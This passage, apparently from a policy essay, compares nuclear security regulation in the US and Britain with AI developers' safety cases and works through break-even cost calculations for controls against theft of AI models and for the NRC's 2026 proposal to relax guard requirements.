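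The White House's Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its general regulations for environmental reviews in 2025. One of them, which the Ninth Circuit had cited, required agencies to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The NRC had never considered itself fully bound by those regulations, so their withdrawal matters less for nuclear plants than for other projects.

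The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also amending its own rules to adopt the findings of one general environmental statement for new reactors (*Regulatory Analysis*, 2026). Once a finding is in the regulations, no one can challenge it in an individual licensing case unless the NRC grants a waiver. If the new statement settles the issue of sabotage as the 1996 one did, opponents of a particular reactor will find it very hard to raise the subject.

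These decisions offer little help to an AI company's critics. At most, they would require a federal agency to study an attack before approving something, and no federal agency currently has to approve an AI model. If Congress created a licensing body, outsiders who thought it had underestimated theft or misuse could face the same burden as the challengers at Limerick, while the developer held most of the relevant records.

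### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a plant will provide "adequate protection" to the public. The Act does not define the phrase, and the NRC has never turned it into a probability, even for accidents. When the NRC proposed numerical safety goals in 1983, it declined to make them binding limits because it doubted that anyone could verify such figures with enough confidence, and it continued to rely on several layers of protection. A plant can therefore comply with its licence without proving that its accident risk is below a set number.

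In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may when it asks for more than that. Under NRC rules, a new requirement for existing plants normally has to increase protection substantially and be worth its cost. The agency can skip that comparison if the requirement is necessary for adequate protection.

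A regulator with no attack rate has a reason to prefer the second route. Showing that a stronger fence is worth its cost would run into the same problem as the cost-benefit analysis of the aircraft rule. To call the fence necessary, the NRC only needs to explain its judgement. The NRC took this route in its June 2026 proposal to relax its security rules, for the one set of new demands that the proposal places on existing power plants. These demands concern small and intermediate quantities of nuclear material stored outside the most heavily guarded area. The NRC classes them as necessary for adequate protection, so it does not have to show that they are worth their cost.

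Plant owners and their supporters complain that the agency sometimes gives neither justification. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Bypasses its Own Regulations*, from a research group that favours nuclear power, accuses NRC staff of imposing a new security position without the analysis the agency's rules require. It also objects that the staff demanded "high assurance" when the legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Neither standard has a number attached, so a plant owner can't tell how many more guards "high assurance" requires.

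Adequate protection has the advantage of clear responsibility, because someone with legal authority has to say that the protection is enough, give reasons and defend them in court. AI safety cases have no equivalent, since the developer judges itself by its own standard and would have to pay for any improvement.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more than meeting a fixed minimum. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually describe as making them as low as reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

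British regulators can often judge compliance without a probability. In most cases, they first ask whether the operator has followed established good practice. An employer who has fitted the standard guard to a standard machine rarely needs to calculate anything. Estimates matter more for new or unusual hazards, where there is no good practice to copy.

Established practice covers some defences against the theft of AI models. Requiring two people to approve any export of secret data is established practice in other fields, and a developer who refused to adopt it would struggle to justify the refusal. There is no established practice for a thousand cooperating AI agents, but a developer could still apply the British test there without forecasting attacks, by calculating how likely an attack would have to be for the test to require a given defence.

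### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis asks how often attacks would have to happen for a protection to be worth its cost:

break-even attempts per year = yearly cost ÷ (reduction in the chance of success × loss from a success)

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on controls that reduce a thief's chance of copying its model from 0.5 to 0.1, and a theft would cost $10 billion in harm (all invented figures). The controls then reduce the expected harm from each attempt by $4 billion (0.4 × $10 billion). They are worth buying if the developer expects more than one attempt every 80 years ($50 million ÷ $4 billion = 0.0125 attempts a year).

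A very rough estimate of the attempt rate is enough here. A developer who declines the controls has to argue that fewer than one group in 80 years will try to steal one of the world's most valuable models, which few people would believe.

The British idea of gross disproportion fits into the same formula. If a precaution is compulsory unless its cost exceeds ten times its benefit, the formula multiplies the loss by ten. The break-even rate then falls to one attempt in 800 years, and a developer who wants to refuse the controls has to argue that attempts are rarer than that, which is even less plausible.

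The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the theft would cost the developer itself $200 million in lost business, the controls would pay for themselves only if somebody attempted it at least once every 19 months or so. A company might honestly decide against them. A regulator who cares about the whole $10 billion would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, so a safety case that uses this method has to list the losses it includes.

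Like conditional estimates, break-even analysis can leave out deterrence and attackers who move to another company. It also needs a credible figure for the reduction in an attacker's chance of success, which is hard to obtain when the attacker is an insider.

A protection that breaks even may not be enough, either. In the example, the thief still succeeds one time in ten after the developer buys the controls. The calculation shows that the $50 million was well spent, but not that the thief's remaining 10% chance of success is acceptable.

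### Enormous losses

The method is most useful for losses of moderate size. With the same controls, which cost $50 million a year and reduce the chance of success by 0.4, the break-even rate falls quickly as the loss grows:

| Loss from one success | Controls are worth buying if attempts happen at least |
|---|---|
| $200 million | Once every 1.6 years |
| $10 billion | Once every 80 years |
| $1 trillion | Once every 8,000 years |
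| $100 trillion | Once every 800,000 years |

The last row corresponds to 10 million deaths if a regulator values preventing each one at $10 million. Nobody could show that attempts are rarer than once in 800,000 years, so the controls pass. But almost any other protection would pass too, so a regulator can't use this test to decide when to stop asking for more. Controls with the same effect that cost $50 billion a year would break even at one attempt in 800 years. Controls that cost $50 million and reduced the thief's chance by only one in a thousand would break even at one attempt in 2,000 years.

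The loss figure can also depend on another probability. A stolen model would kill 10 million people only if somebody who wanted to use it that way got hold of it and succeeded. If one theft in 10,000 led to such a catastrophe, the expected loss per theft would be $10 billion, and the break-even rate would be one attempt in 80 years again. If analysts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in a million, the break-even rate could be anywhere between one attempt in 8,000 years and five attempts every four years. The developer would not have to estimate the number of thieves, but would need an equally uncertain estimate of what they would do with the model.

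Break-even rates can still help a developer decide what to buy first. Suppose a second control costs $5 million a year and reduces the thief's chance of success by 0.1. With a $10 billion loss, it breaks even at one attempt in 200 years, so it is better value than the $50 million package. The ranking is the same for any size of loss, provided both controls address the same theft. Comparing a theft control with a misuse control would again require some view of how common theft and misuse are.

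### The price of relaxing security rules

The same calculation works in reverse when a regulator wants to save money by removing protections. The NRC estimates that its June 2026 proposal, which would allow fewer guards and drills, would save a net $45.2 million to $51.8 million a year. Nearly all of that would go to the industry. On the lower estimate, the agency would save $3.4 million of the $561 million total over 30 years.

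The NRC's summary of costs and benefits describes the remaining effects, such as greater efficiency and clearer rules, only in words, and gives no figure for any change in the risk of attack. Its environmental assessment makes a preliminary finding of no significant effect because the changes are administrative or procedural, or "provide an equivalent level of safety". That may be true of the drug-testing paperwork in the same proposal, but it is a much stronger claim to make about the number of armed guards.

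If a successful attack on a plant caused $10 billion in harm, the savings would disappear if the changes led to one additional successful attack nationwide every 190 to 220 years. With about 95 power reactors in the United States, that is roughly one additional success in 19,000 years of reactor operation. The harm could easily be greater, since the Japanese government expects the Fukushima accident to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. With a $100 billion loss, one additional success in roughly 190,000 years of reactor operation would cancel the savings.

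Even these rates are generous to the proposal, because the savings include changes to drug testing and record-keeping that have little to do with stopping an armed attack. The savings from fewer guards and drills alone must be smaller, so an even smaller increase in risk would outweigh them.

None of this shows that the proposal is bad. A plant with fewer guards and better barriers might save money and be just as well defended. But the NRC would need to be confident that the increase in risk is tiny, and it plans to run fewer of the mock attacks that could test this. It could publish the break-even figure and explain why it expects the real increase to be smaller. It could do this without forecasting attacks or revealing anything about any plant's defences.
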